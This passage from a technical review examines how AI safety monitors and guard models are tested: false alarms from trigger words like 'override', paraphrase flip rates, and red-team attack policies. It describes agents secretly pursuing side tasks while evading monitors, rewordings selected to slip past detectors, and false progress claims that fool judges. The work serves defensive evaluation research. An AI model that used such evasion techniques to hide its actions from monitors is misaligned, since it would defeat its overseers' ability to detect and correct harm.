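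Lek and colleagues also tested each of 250 safe responses twice, once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one, and asked the guards to judge only the response. With the unsafe prompt, the share of flagged responses rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It barely changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which have separate templates for judging responses. A monitor that lets the prompt affect its judgment of the response could flag an agent for refusing a harmful request.

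### Position and trigger words

Injected instructions come late in the prompt in the training data of many defences, so position can become a cue too. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested this on Llama 3 and Mistral models trained with StruQ or SecAlign, two methods that teach a model to disregard injected instructions. They put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the Llama model with StruQ refused 6% of first questions and 90% of second ones. For the Mistral model with SecAlign, the figures were 1% and 90%.

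The Llama prompt probably exaggerates the problem. Its second question was in a separate "input" slot, which StruQ reserves for data, not instructions, so the model may have been behaving as trained. That explanation doesn't fit Mistral, whose prompt had both questions in the user's message. The study also counted any response without a recognisable answer as a refusal, so some of these failures may be muddled responses rather than false alarms.

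For trigger words, the design calls for three versions of each harmless prompt: the original, one with a trigger word and one with a neutral technical term of similar length. Li, Yu and colleagues state that neutral terms did not raise refusals, but they give no figures. Their published results compare several thousand ordinary harmless prompts with NotInject's 113 three-word prompts, and then with the same 113 prompts after deletion of the trigger words. The guards' false-positive rates were:

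| Guard | Ordinary prompts | Three trigger words | Same prompts, words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The paper claims that a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50 points. This is based on the gap between the first two columns, but the prompts had three trigger words, and the gap is 40 to 50 points for only two guards. The last column is a better comparison because the rest of the text is the same. Deleting the trigger words removes 30 of ProtectAI v2's 40 extra points but only 11 of LakeraGuard's 49, so most of LakeraGuard's extra alarms must have another cause. Deletion can also leave an ungrammatical sentence that itself sets off the guard, in which case the words matter somewhat more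 than these differences suggest. LakeraGuard's rate is also uncertain, because this commercial product flagged only 20% of the same prompts in Li and Liu's test.

Suspicious words can also combine with a text's topic to cause false alarms. In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), models trained with SecAlign refused 3% to 7% of harmless texts that used words such as "ignore" or "override" in everyday contexts, but 45% to 65% when the text also concerned security. Similarly, *PIDS-Bench* (2026) traces a simple linear detector's false alarms on harmless security questions to words such as "disregard" and "instructions". A test that inserts trigger words only into everyday prompts would miss many of these false alarms.

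### Tool results and the topic of deception

A monitor of agents also has to read tool results, whose format may itself act as a cue. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured false alarms on harmless tool results from AgentDojo and τ-bench, two benchmarks of agent tasks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool results and 66.9% of τ-bench's, which are in the structured data format JSON. Another detector, Horizon-Labs, flagged 0.0% of AgentDojo's tool results and 0.7% of τ-bench's. Tool results differ from web pages in more than format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. Still, a low false-positive rate on prose is weak evidence of a low rate on transcripts. False alarms also accumulate over a run. If one alarm stops the agent, ProtectAI v2 would stop 69% of AgentDojo's tasks.

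The same words can set off a monitor more often in one application than in another. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) put NotInject's trigger words into harmless requests to six kinds of assistant. ProtectAI v2 flagged 27% of the requests to a Python assistant and 82% of those to a travel assistant.

Detectors that read a model's activations can react to a topic. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) discusses an earlier study of deception probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The probes separated deceptive from honest responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999, but they partly fired on scenarios that were about deception. An honest agent summarising a fraud trial might set off such a probe. Comparing honest answers about fraud with honest answers about another subject would test this.

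### A monitor that never raises an alarm

A monitor that never flags anything passes every test in this section. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections in long documents, tested two detectors that raised no false alarms but missed every attack, and two that flagged everything. Llama Guard 3 had a near-perfect result on NotInject in 2024 but detected only 28% of prompt injections, which it was not built to detect. ShieldGemma raised no false alarms on NotInject, but two of its three sizes had an average F1 of about 35% on the harmful-content benchmarks that Lek and colleagues used.

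The test therefore also needs misbehaving transcripts that contain the same words. HaloGuard similarly pairs harmful prompts with benign twins that share their wording.

A filter that only matches fixed text patterns can do well on harmless prompts. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) used such a filter as its baseline, and it flagged only 3 of the 339 prompts in NotInject. The same filter had a false-positive rate of 31.8% on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks.

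### When a word does raise the odds of harm

A developer might accept some extra alarms because a word really does make misbehaviour more likely. Whether that is reasonable depends on the base rate, the share of transcripts in actual use that contain misbehaviour. Suppose "override" occurs in 20% of misbehaving transcripts and 1% of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the word multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 20:

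$$\text{odds after seeing the word} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{0.20}{0.01}.$$

In a test set with equal numbers of misbehaving and harmless transcripts, 95% of the alarms from a monitor that flags on this word alone are correct. If only one transcript in 1,000 contains misbehaviour, the word appears in 20 misbehaving and 999 harmless transcripts out of 100,000, so 98% of the alarms are false. Flagging every transcript with the word is still worthwhile if missing a case of misbehaviour is more than about 50 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

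LLaDA-Guard makes the assumption about base rates explicit. Its score estimates

$$s = \log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe}),$$

which measures how much better the label "unsafe" explains the text $x$ than the label "safe" does. It flags the text when $s > 0$, a threshold that assumes unsafe and safe texts are equally common. With one unsafe text in 1,000 and equal costs for both errors, the threshold should be $\log 999 \approx 6.9$. Lek and colleagues used equal odds in part because the real ratio is often unknown. It may be very low if the monitor looks only for completed harm. According to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), fewer than 1% of submissions to a public challenge to attack an email assistant fully succeeded.

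The argument from odds applies only when the rest of the transcript doesn't settle whether the agent misbehaved. Once a monitor has established that the user permitted the deletion and that the agent deleted nothing else, the word "override" adds no information, however often it appears alongside misbehaviour in other transcripts. NotInject's prompts are complete and harmless, so a capable detector can judge them without relying on the odds. For a weaker detector, the extra false alarms may still be acceptable in exchange for catching more attacks.

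In Li and Liu's experiments, training InjecGuard with more added harmless sentences reduced false alarms but also made it miss more attacks. With 500 such sentences instead of 1,000, it flagged 25.4% of the harmless texts in NotInject and detected 80.6% of attacks. With 2,000, it flagged 7.4% and detected 71.1%. If these rates held for 10,000 texts with trigger words, 100 of them attacks, the version trained with 2,000 sentences would raise about 1,780 fewer false alarms and miss about nine more attacks than the version trained with 500. If half the texts were attacks, it would raise only 900 fewer false alarms and miss about 470 more attacks.

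## Does the verdict survive when incriminating wording is paraphrased away?

Adding "override" to a harmless transcript can reveal false alarms. To look for missed misbehaviour, a developer can remove the incriminating words from a transcript of misbehaviour without changing what the agent did. Suppose an agent with no permission to delete anything writes "I'll wipe these files anyway" before it runs the command. An editor changes this to "Next, the older files." The user's request, the command and its result stay the same, so the run is still misbehaviour, and a monitor that flagged the original should also flag the edited version.

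Software engineers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. It links the outputs for two related inputs, so a tester can find errors without knowing the correct output for either. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) gives paraphrase as a simple example for language models, whose output should not change when only the wording of the input does. If a monitor flags one version and clears the other, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, though matching verdicts may both be wrong.

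The main measure is the flip rate, the share of source items whose verdict changes under at least one rewording that preserves the meaning. The change in score is also worth recording. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall in suspicion from 0.95 to 0.55 does not change the verdict, but it shows that much of the score depended on the wording.

### What an editor may reword

*AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agent security, divides a run into user queries, tool calls, tool results and agent replies. An editor may reword the replies, and the written reasoning if the transcript includes it. The editor must leave the user's query unchanged because it defines what the agent was allowed to do, and the tool calls and results because they record what it did.

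*Gaming the Judge* (2026) applies the same division to agents that browse the web. Each step of a run is a triple $(o_i, c_i, a_i)$ of observation, reasoning and action, and the edited run is

$$\tilde{T} = \big((o_i, \tilde{c}_i, a_i)\big)_{i=1}^{K},$$

where only the reasoning $c_i$ has changed. Telling the agent to use milder language and running it again would be easier, but the agent might then also act differently.

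Sometimes, however, the wording is part of what the agent did. If the agent emails a threat to a supplier, softening the email changes the agent's action. Similarly, if the agent deletes files and then says in its closing report that nothing has changed, it has lied to the user, and a paraphrase that drops the lie makes the run less bad. When deciding what to reword, the editor therefore has to consider what the agent does with each sentence, not where the sentence appears in the transcript.

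The narration may also contain the only evidence. Suppose an agent pays $500 into a friend's account instead of the supplier's, and only its own remark reveals this. If the paraphrase removes that remark, no monitor could know, so a missed flag would reflect lost evidence rather than reliance on a shortcut. One way to exclude such cases is to delete all the narration, give the rest to a competent reader, and keep only the transcripts that the reader still judges correctly. Tuesday's run would pass because the request and the command are enough to judge it.

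Agents' narration carries useful information in practice. The judges in *Gaming the Judge* had to decide whether web agents had completed their tasks. When the judges couldn't see the agents' reasoning, many recognised a smaller share of the real successes, with drops of up to 13 percentage points.

### Neutral rewording as the control

A neutral rewording changes the phrasing without regard to which words look suspicious. A targeted rewording removes a class of words listed in advance, such as "anyway", "override" and "wipe". A selected rewording is one the tester keeps because it lowered a given monitor's score. The neutral version is the control for the other two, because any rewording can change a monitor's score slightly.

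Suppose a monitor misses 8 of 100 misbehaving transcripts in their original wording, 13 after neutral rewording and 31 after targeted rewording. Removing the listed words then accounts for 18 of the 23 additional misses, and rewording in general accounts for the other 5.

Selecting the lowest-scoring paraphrase also needs a control because it can lower the score by chance. If every rewording shifts the score at random, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest of ten scores will average about 0.15 below the original even though no particular word matters. A fair test compares that score with the lowest of ten neutral rewordings. As with contrast sets, texts selected against one monitor can't be used to compare it fairly with another.

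### Six guard models

The most detailed study of neutral rewording, *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), tested guard models on single chatbot answers. It covered two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. The guards scored each answer from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), the reverse of a suspicion score, and answers below 0.5 counted as unsafe.

Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, generated the answers in response to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about implicit hate speech. The same model was told to rephrase each answer while keeping its meaning and tone. It then checked whether each rephrasing meant the same as the original, and Pinneri and Louizos dropped those it rejected.

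One guard gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. The word "unsafe" may have acted as a cue, but confirming this would require changing only that word. Pinneri and Louizos also wrote a set of refusals by hand and placed them after many different prompts. Llama Guard 8B gave each of the 19 alternative wordings an average score of about 0.96 or more, but averages can hide rare but extreme failures. For 12 of the wordings, the score fell more than 0.9 below that of the standard refusal on at least one prompt.

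For the automatic rewordings, the flip rates depended on the score of the original answer:

| Guard | Original 0 to 0.25 ("unsafe") | Between ("ambiguous") | Original 0.75 to 1 ("safe") | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% | 44.5% |
| Llama Guard 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% | 50.9% |
| Granite 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% | 27.9% |
| Granite 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% | 28.4% |
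| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% | 29.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% | 35.0% |

On average, the smaller model in every family flips its verdict more often than the larger one, by between 0.5 and 6.4 points. This pattern doesn't hold in every bin. The larger Granite model flips far more often than the smaller one on confidently unsafe answers, and the larger Llama Guard flips more often than the smaller one on ambiguous answers, though by a smaller margin.

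The means give each bin equal weight, however many answers it holds. Pinneri and Louizos don't publish the number of answers per bin, but the percentages allow a rough estimate. A bin with a flip rate of 0.06% must hold at least 1,500 or so answers, because one flip among fewer would give a higher rate. The unsafe end seems to hold far fewer. Among all answers that scored below 0.5, the flip rate was 79.66% for the larger Granite model and 67.44% for the smaller, rates that match 47 of 59 and 29 of 43. The other four guards' rates also fit counts below 60, which would be very unlikely if the real counts were in the thousands.

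If these counts are right, the 60.0% and 35.7% flip rates for confidently unsafe answers could be as few as 3 of 5 and 5 of 14, and chance could easily produce a gap like that. If each answer is weighted equally, rather than each bin, the larger Granite model would have flipped on roughly 4% of answers and the smaller on roughly 6%. That reverses the order in the unsafe bin, so the Granite results are weak evidence about the effect of model size.

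The high flip rates at the unsafe end also have a partly statistical explanation. When a guard rates nearly everything as safe, some of its few "unsafe" verdicts will be accidents of phrasing that flip when the text is reworded. The flip rate doesn't measure which verdict was right, so some flips may have corrected mistakes.

### How many rewordings?

More rewordings give the monitor more chances to flip. If each of $n$ rewordings independently flips the verdict with probability $p$, the chance of at least one flip is

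$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 5%, at least one of three rewordings flips the verdict on 14% of items, and at least one of ten flips it on 40%, although the monitor is equally sensitive to wording in both tests. In practice the share of flipped items grows more slowly with the number of rewordings, because items close to the threshold tend to flip under many rewordings and clear-cut items under none.

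Pinneri and Louizos don't give the number of rewordings per answer, so a flip rate of 50% in their study can't be compared with 50% in another. Comparisons among their six guards are safer, as long as all six received the same rewordings. A filter complicates comparison by leaving some items with more rewordings than others. A tester can avoid the problem by using the same number of rewordings for every item and also publishing the share of individual rewordings that flip a verdict, which doesn't grow with $n$.

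### Training a guard to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards on sets of rewordings, without any human labels. A guard scores all $n$ versions of an answer, a rule turns the scores $p_i$ into one target $\hat{p}$, and training reduces the average distance from it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|.$$

Using the mean as the target made the guards more lenient. Scores drifted upwards until some guards rated no answer confidently unsafe, and their accuracy fell on BeaverTails, a benchmark of answers with human safety labels. Using the median also lowered accuracy.

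Their preferred rule converts the scores to log-odds, then sets a target based on how skewed they are. The target is the 25th percentile if a few versions score much higher than the rest, and the 75th if a few score much lower. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, it is the 40th percentile, which is slightly cautious. For example, scores of 0.2, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.9 have a mean of 0.41, but the rule sets a target of about 0.24, so one flattering phrase can't pull the other three versions towards "safe".

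After this training, the mean of the three bins fell for all six guards, including from 50.9% to 18.2% for Llama Guard 1B and from 35.0% to 6.5% for ShieldGemma 2B. For two of the larger guards, the published means don't match the published bins. When recalculated from the bins, the mean fell from 44.5% to 27.8% for Llama Guard 8B and from 27.9% to 5.3% for Granite 8B. The smaller models in the Llama Guard and ShieldGemma families no longer had the higher means. Changes in accuracy on BeaverTails ranged from −0.1 to +3.3 percentage points.

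These gains are less reliable than they look, because training moves answers between bins. Pinneri and Louizos show how much this can matter with temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds score by the same number. This moves probabilities towards 0.5 but never across it, so no verdict changes. Yet it cut ShieldGemma 2B's mean flip rate from 35.0% to 1.0%, only by moving answers between bins.

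The flip rates on either side of 0.5 don't have this weakness, although training can still change which answers fall on which side. After training, answers that the guard rated unsafe flipped less often in all six models. For example, the rate fell from 79% to 37% for Llama Guard 1B and from 80% to 65% for Granite 8B. But answers that the guard rated safe flipped more often in five of the six, and for ShieldGemma 2B the rate rose from 0.8% to 3.6%. There seem to have been far more safe answers than unsafe ones, so the total number of flips may well have risen.

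Pinneri and Louizos also tested styles that were absent from the training data, including legalese, mock Shakespeare and pirate talk. After training on paraphrases, every guard again flipped less often on answers it had confidently rated unsafe, but three flipped more often on answers they had confidently rated safe. For Granite 8B, the flip rate on those safe answers rose from 19% to 27%. The training seems to have made the guards' unsafe verdicts more stable, but style still affected their verdicts.

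### Changes of style

That study did not establish which verdicts on the reworded answers were correct. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) did so for 100 answers, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote every answer as a bulleted list, a formal news item and a story, with instructions to keep the keywords and the information. A person then labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels, and the new labels matched the originals for all the lists and stories and 99% of the news items.

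Rewriting the answers as stories increased misses the most. The judge from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, missed 6 of the 50 harmful answers in their original form and 18 as stories. ShieldGemma's misses rose from 25 to 35 and WildGuard's from 1 to 6, while Llama Guard 3's fell from 2 to 1. The increase for HarmBench's judge is unlikely to be due to chance, but WildGuard's increase of five answers is weaker evidence. Rewriting the answers as lists changed the miss counts little.

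The three judges that missed more harmful stories also raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones. HarmBench's judge wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless originals but 14% of the harmless stories. Part of the change was therefore a general shift towards "safe" verdicts, which a lower threshold for flagging stories might offset. It would be more serious if the judges had become worse at telling harmful answers from harmless ones, which the tester can check by comparing the AUROC before and after rewriting.

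The rewriting model was instructed to keep the keywords, so missing keywords are an unlikely explanation. The story format itself may have been a cue for harmlessness, perhaps because fiction in the training data was mostly harmless. Stories also tend to be longer and spread the harmful content out, so a plain text of the same length would have been a useful control.

*Gaming the Judge* tested nine judges on 800 agent runs. Rewriting the agent's reasoning in a different style, with no new claims, typically led judges to accept 5 to 10 percentage points more failed runs as successes. Adding false claims of progress had a larger effect, at 20 to 30 points for some judges. Only the style change is a paraphrase, because false claims change what the agent asserts. Even so, a judge that checked those claims against the recorded actions should still have rejected them. Judges with similar F1 scores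 on the original runs differed widely in how much the rewriting affected them, so those scores were a poor guide to robustness.

### Rewordings selected against the monitor

Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, tested five detectors of harmful prompts for image generators. One was their own, HyPE, which learns what harmless prompts look like and flags anything too far from them. They ran a paraphrasing program against each detector separately, using that detector's verdicts to guide the wording.

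On one set of harmful prompts, the detectors missed between 1% and 66% in the original wording. After the milder of two levels of paraphrasing, the published evasion rates were between 27% and 94%. HyPE had the lowest rate both before and after paraphrasing. On a second set, the detectors missed 34% to 97% in the original wording, and the evasion rates after paraphrasing were 51% to 100%.

The detector with the 100% evasion rate had already missed 97% of the prompts, so the paraphrases can explain very little of its failure. It is also unclear whether the evasion rates include prompts that a detector had already missed, so subtracting the earlier miss rates from them could be misleading. But earlier misses are too few to explain how much the initially strong detectors deteriorated. One went from missing 5% of the first set to an evasion rate of 82%.

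Maljkovic and colleagues' evaluation can't show how much the detectors relied on particular words, because they report no neutral paraphrases for comparison and no human check that the selected paraphrases were still harmful. A program that searches for wording a detector will accept may make the prompt harmless, in which case the detector is right to accept it.

### Checking that the meaning survived

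Faulty rewordings can make even a perfect monitor look unstable. If 10% of rewordings change the correct verdict and each item has five, a monitor that is always right will change its verdict at least once on about 41% of items. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that tests of this type always produce some false alarms, even when a language model does the rewording.

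A paraphrase can slightly change a sentence's meaning, as one of Pinneri and Louizos's own examples shows. When "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", Llama Guard 8B's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. But the second sentence lets authorised people in. In a remark about a group of people, that could be the difference between exclusion and ordinary security, so the guard may have been reacting to the change in meaning.

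They tested their filter on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted were nearly equivalent according to those ratings. This precision exceeded 90% only at a setting that accepted just 6.5% of the equivalent pairs. Precision is probably higher in actual use, because most rewordings from a paraphrasing model should be equivalent to the original, whereas only a quarter of the test pairs were. If four in five rewordings were equivalent, the same error rates would make 96% of the accepted ones correct. But a paraphrasing model's mistakes are likely to be subtler than the mismatches in the test pairs, and harder for the filter to catch.

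People can check a sample of the filter's decisions. In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (2025), Claude 3 Opus decided whether a question and its rewording asked for the same information, and the researchers then reviewed both accepted and rejected cases. Checking the rejected cases matters because a filter that rejects every unusual phrasing leaves only easy rewordings, so the measured flip rate will be too low.

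Blind relabelling, as in *Know Thy Judge*, tests equivalence more directly. The labeller sees only the reworded text, so the old label can't influence the new one. This establishes that the correct verdict is the same, which is enough to measure a flip rate, but it can miss a change in how harmful the text is. A rewording may turn a clearly harmful answer into a barely harmful one, in which case a lower score from the monitor is not an error.

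A program can compare the tool calls and results in the original and paraphrased agent transcripts and reject any paraphrase that altered one. If the editor has changed words inside a command, such as a comment or the name of a temporary file, running both versions in a sandbox will show whether they leave the system in the same state. A human then needs to read only the narration, to check that the paraphrase hasn't added or removed an admission, lie or promise.

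### A monitor that always gives the same answer

A monitor that clears every transcript has a flip rate of zero. ShieldGemma comes close to this in Pinneri and Louizos's data. Both ShieldGemma sizes had lower mean flip rates than either Llama Guard model, but they were 48% accurate on BeaverTails, compared with 69% and 72% for the Llama Guard models.

The tester can instead measure contrast consistency on sets of one original transcript and its rewordings, all with the same correct verdict. The tester needs to report results for misbehaving and harmless transcripts separately, because a monitor that clears everything would score 0% on the misbehaving sets and 100% on the harmless ones.

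A monitor with a higher flip rate can still be the better one. Suppose one monitor flags 60 of 100 misbehaving transcripts, still flags 57 of them under every rewording of the agent's narration, and never changes its verdict on the 40 it missed. Its flip rate is 3%. A second monitor flags 90, still flags 75 of them under every rewording, and changes its verdict on 2 of the 10 it missed, so its flip rate is 17%. If the two have the same false-positive rate, the second is better because it catches 18 more transcripts under every rewording.

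## What does a red-team attack policy test that edited transcripts do not?

Contrast sets, added trigger words and paraphrases all depend on an editor's guess about what the monitor reacts to. An editor who suspects the word "anyway" can remove it, but a cue nobody has thought of goes untested. An attack policy, which is a procedure or model that generates new misbehaving transcripts, can expose such cues. It usually does this by giving an agent a harmful task in a sandbox and letting the agent choose how to complete it.

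Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the unauthorised deletions in a fixed test set, and removing "anyway" and other listed words from the transcripts hardly changes that. The developer then tells an agent to delete files without permission and without using any of those words. If the monitor catches only 60% of the new runs, they must differ from the fixed set in some other way that affects the monitor's verdicts. The red-team policy has exposed a weakness that the developer had not listed, but its cause is still unknown. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call such discoveries "unknown unknowns" and consider them valuable even when nobody calculates a rate from them.

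Runs from a red-team policy also contain no traces of editing, because the commands actually produced the tool results. The drawback is that two such runs differ in many ways at once, whereas an editor can change a single detail.

### Counting only the attempts that succeed

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack's success rate is an estimate of a quantity that depends on the distribution of attacks, the criterion for success and the conditions of the test. The same is true of a monitor's detection rate. For a policy $\pi$, the quantity to measure is

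$$D(\pi) = P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{harmful task succeeded}),$$

taken over transcripts drawn from $\pi$, with the monitor's threshold already fixed on harmless runs.

The condition matters because failed attempts are often easy to spot. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts. Sixty fail clumsily, and the monitor flags them all. The other 40 succeed, and the monitor flags 10 of those. Its detection rate is 70% overall but only 25% among the attempts that did harm. A clumsier agent would raise the overall figure even if the monitor stayed the same.

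The result also depends on correctly identifying which attempts succeeded. If the program that checks for success counts 6 of the 60 clumsy failures as successes, the monitor seems to have caught 16 of 46 successful attempts, or 35%. Detection rates for weak and strong agents can also cover different kinds of misbehaviour, because a weak agent may complete only the easy tasks.

### METR's early measurements

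METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published early work on monitorability evaluations in January 2026. Each agent had to complete one of six main tasks and, without alerting a monitor, one of nine secret side tasks. The monitor saw the main task and the transcript and estimated the probability that the agent was pursuing something else. METR set a separate threshold for each agent-monitor pair so that the monitor flagged 5% of the runs without a side task.

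The main measure, "percent uncaught", is the share of all side-task runs in which the agent succeeded and the monitor did not flag it. If $s$ is the agent's success rate, this equals $s(1-D)$, or 30% in the example above. The measure depends on the agent's skill as well as the monitor's weakness. If the agent succeeded in 90 attempts instead of 40 and $D$ stayed at 25%, percent uncaught would rise to about 68%. Refusals lower it, and one of METR's agents, o3-pro, almost always refused three of the side tasks. METR also published results for successful side tasks only, which are closer to $D$.

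More capable monitors generally caught more, and more capable agents got past monitors more often. METR measured capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. But some of the weaker monitors' misses were transcripts too long for them to process, which METR gave a suspicion score of zero. This affected 23% of runs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7% for DeepSeek R1.

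METR calculated 95% intervals by repeatedly resampling the runs. With the thresholds held fixed, most were up to about 10 percentage points wide. When METR also recalculated the threshold for each resample, some widened to about 50 points, because only about 6 of 120 innocent runs determine a 5% threshold. Even these intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of side tasks. Nine other side tasks might have given quite different results.

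### The same tasks with different agents

Changing the agent is a simple way to vary the policy. *BraveGuard* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) ran the same benchmark of harmful tasks with four different models controlling OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model operate a computer, and gave the same transcripts to every detector it tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a detector, caught 53% of the unsafe runs when GPT-5.5 was the agent and 78% when Gemini 3.1 Pro was.

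Feng and colleagues don't publish false-positive rates, but their accuracy, detection rates and F1 scores fit a total of 263 runs per agent, which is enough to work them out. The table compares GPT-5.4 as a detector with one of the guards they trained, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama Guard:

| Agent | Unsafe / safe runs | GPT-5.4: unsafe flagged | GPT-5.4: safe flagged | Trained guard: unsafe flagged | Trained guard: safe flagged |
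|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 195 / 68 | 85% | 57% | 93% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 187 / 76 | 83% | 50% | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 244 / 19 | 88% | 63% | 91% | 47% |
| Qwen3-235B | 227 / 36 | 86% | 53% | 91% | 19% |

The trained guard has a higher detection rate on GPT-5.5's runs than on Claude's. But it also flagged 47% of GPT-5.5's safe runs, compared with 17% of Claude's, so at least part of the difference is a greater tendency to flag GPT-5.5's transcripts. GPT-5.5's style could be acting as a cue, or its safe runs may have come closer to harm. Every run began with a harmful task, and the safe ones are presumably those where the agent refused, failed or stopped. Because the tasks were all harmful, these false-positive rates don't show how often the detectors would flag ordinary work.

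On Claude's runs, each detector caught 155 of the 187 unsafe cases, but GPT-5.4 raised almost three times as many false alarms as the trained guard. But the guard had an advantage because its training data also came from OpenClaw. A sister model based on Qwen3-Guard did much worse on R-Judge, whose records have a different format. It flagged 91% of the unsafe records and, by the same calculation, about 80% of the safe ones.

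### How much does the policy know about the monitor?

Feng and colleagues used fixed tasks that they had not adapted to any detector. METR's agents were told to avoid detection but received no feedback from the monitor. These results estimate how often a monitor catches agents that have not learned its particular weaknesses, but not how it would perform against an agent that had.

A developer can also build a policy against one monitor and then test it on another. If the second monitor misses many of the policy's transcripts, the two monitors probably share a weakness, perhaps because they had the same teacher or similar training data. If it catches nearly all of them, that is weaker evidence of robustness, because it may have different weaknesses that the policy was not built to exploit.

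The most demanding test gives the attack policy feedback from the monitor under test. The resulting miss rate shows how often this policy could evade the monitor with this amount of feedback, and a better policy might evade it more often. The rate doesn't estimate how often the monitor misses ordinary misbehaviour.

Tests of agents suggest that adapting an attack to its target can make it much more successful. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in January 2025, describes tests of whether injected instructions could take control of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases, and the strongest new one, which red-teamers had developed for that model, succeeded in 81%. They developed it on one set of user tasks and tested it on another, so the increase wasn't just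 the result of picking lucky attempts. A policy that receives feedback from a monitor also needs to be tested on tasks that weren't used to develop it.

### Why the number of attempts matters

If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of missing each successful attempt, it has a 65% chance of missing at least one of ten. That figure helps show whether a weakness exists. But if the first alarm stops the agent, the agent has only a 10% chance of avoiding detection on its first successful attempt, and if it is caught, it makes no later attempts. Readers told only that the policy "succeeded in 65% of cases" won't know that the figure assumes the agent can continue after an alarm.

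Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) likewise cites earlier work in which success rates varied with the attack budget.

As with repeated rewordings, the real rate usually grows more slowly than this calculation implies. When CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance of succeeding on every try, the rate would have risen to almost 100%. Some attacks must therefore have had a chance much lower than 57%, so results for each task are more informative than a single average.

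Attempts in an adaptive search also depend on one another. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial rather than a hundred. A tester should therefore state how many attempts the policy made per task, how many times it started over, and whether the published rate counts single attempts or the best of several.

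### From a miss to a suspected cue

A missed transcript doesn't show why the monitor was wrong. In METR's results for GPT-5, monitors caught 80% of the agent's successful side tasks on average when they could read its reasoning, and 52% when they couldn't. (METR corrected these figures in July 2026. The gap it first published was 53 points, not 28.) Hiding the reasoning may have removed evidence that the monitors needed. It may also have removed open admissions that they relied on even though the actions alone were enough to judge the run. METR acknowledges that some of its side tasks left so little trace that no monitor could reasonably be expected to catch them.

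A matched edit can test a suspected cue. Suppose a monitor misses 30 successful runs, and the developer notices that none of them contains "anyway", which is common in the runs it catches. The developer makes two copies of each missed run, adding "anyway" to the agent's narration in one and a neutral word in the other, and leaves the actions unchanged. If the monitor flags 21 of the copies with "anyway" and 3 of those with the neutral word, "anyway" accounts for about 18 of the 21 changed verdicts.

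The neutral copies control for chance, as with paraphrases selected for their low scores. If the suspected cue is something reassuring in the missed runs, the developer removes it instead. In either case, the developer should repeat the edit on new runs from the policy, because a pattern noticed in 30 transcripts may be a coincidence.

If adding "anyway" raises suspicion by a similar amount in harmless runs, the monitor is responding to the word whether or not the action was permitted. But if the edit makes no difference to the missed runs, the developer has ruled out only that cue in those runs and still doesn't know why the monitor missed them.

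### The false comfort of a weak policy

If a monitor catches all 40 successful runs from a policy, the tester can be 95% confident that the monitor's miss rate is below about 7%, provided the runs are independent. This bound applies only to that policy. METR had not trained its agents to hide their side tasks, and they made a considered attempt to do so in only a small minority of runs. The same monitors may therefore detect a smaller share of side tasks by agents with more practice at hiding them.

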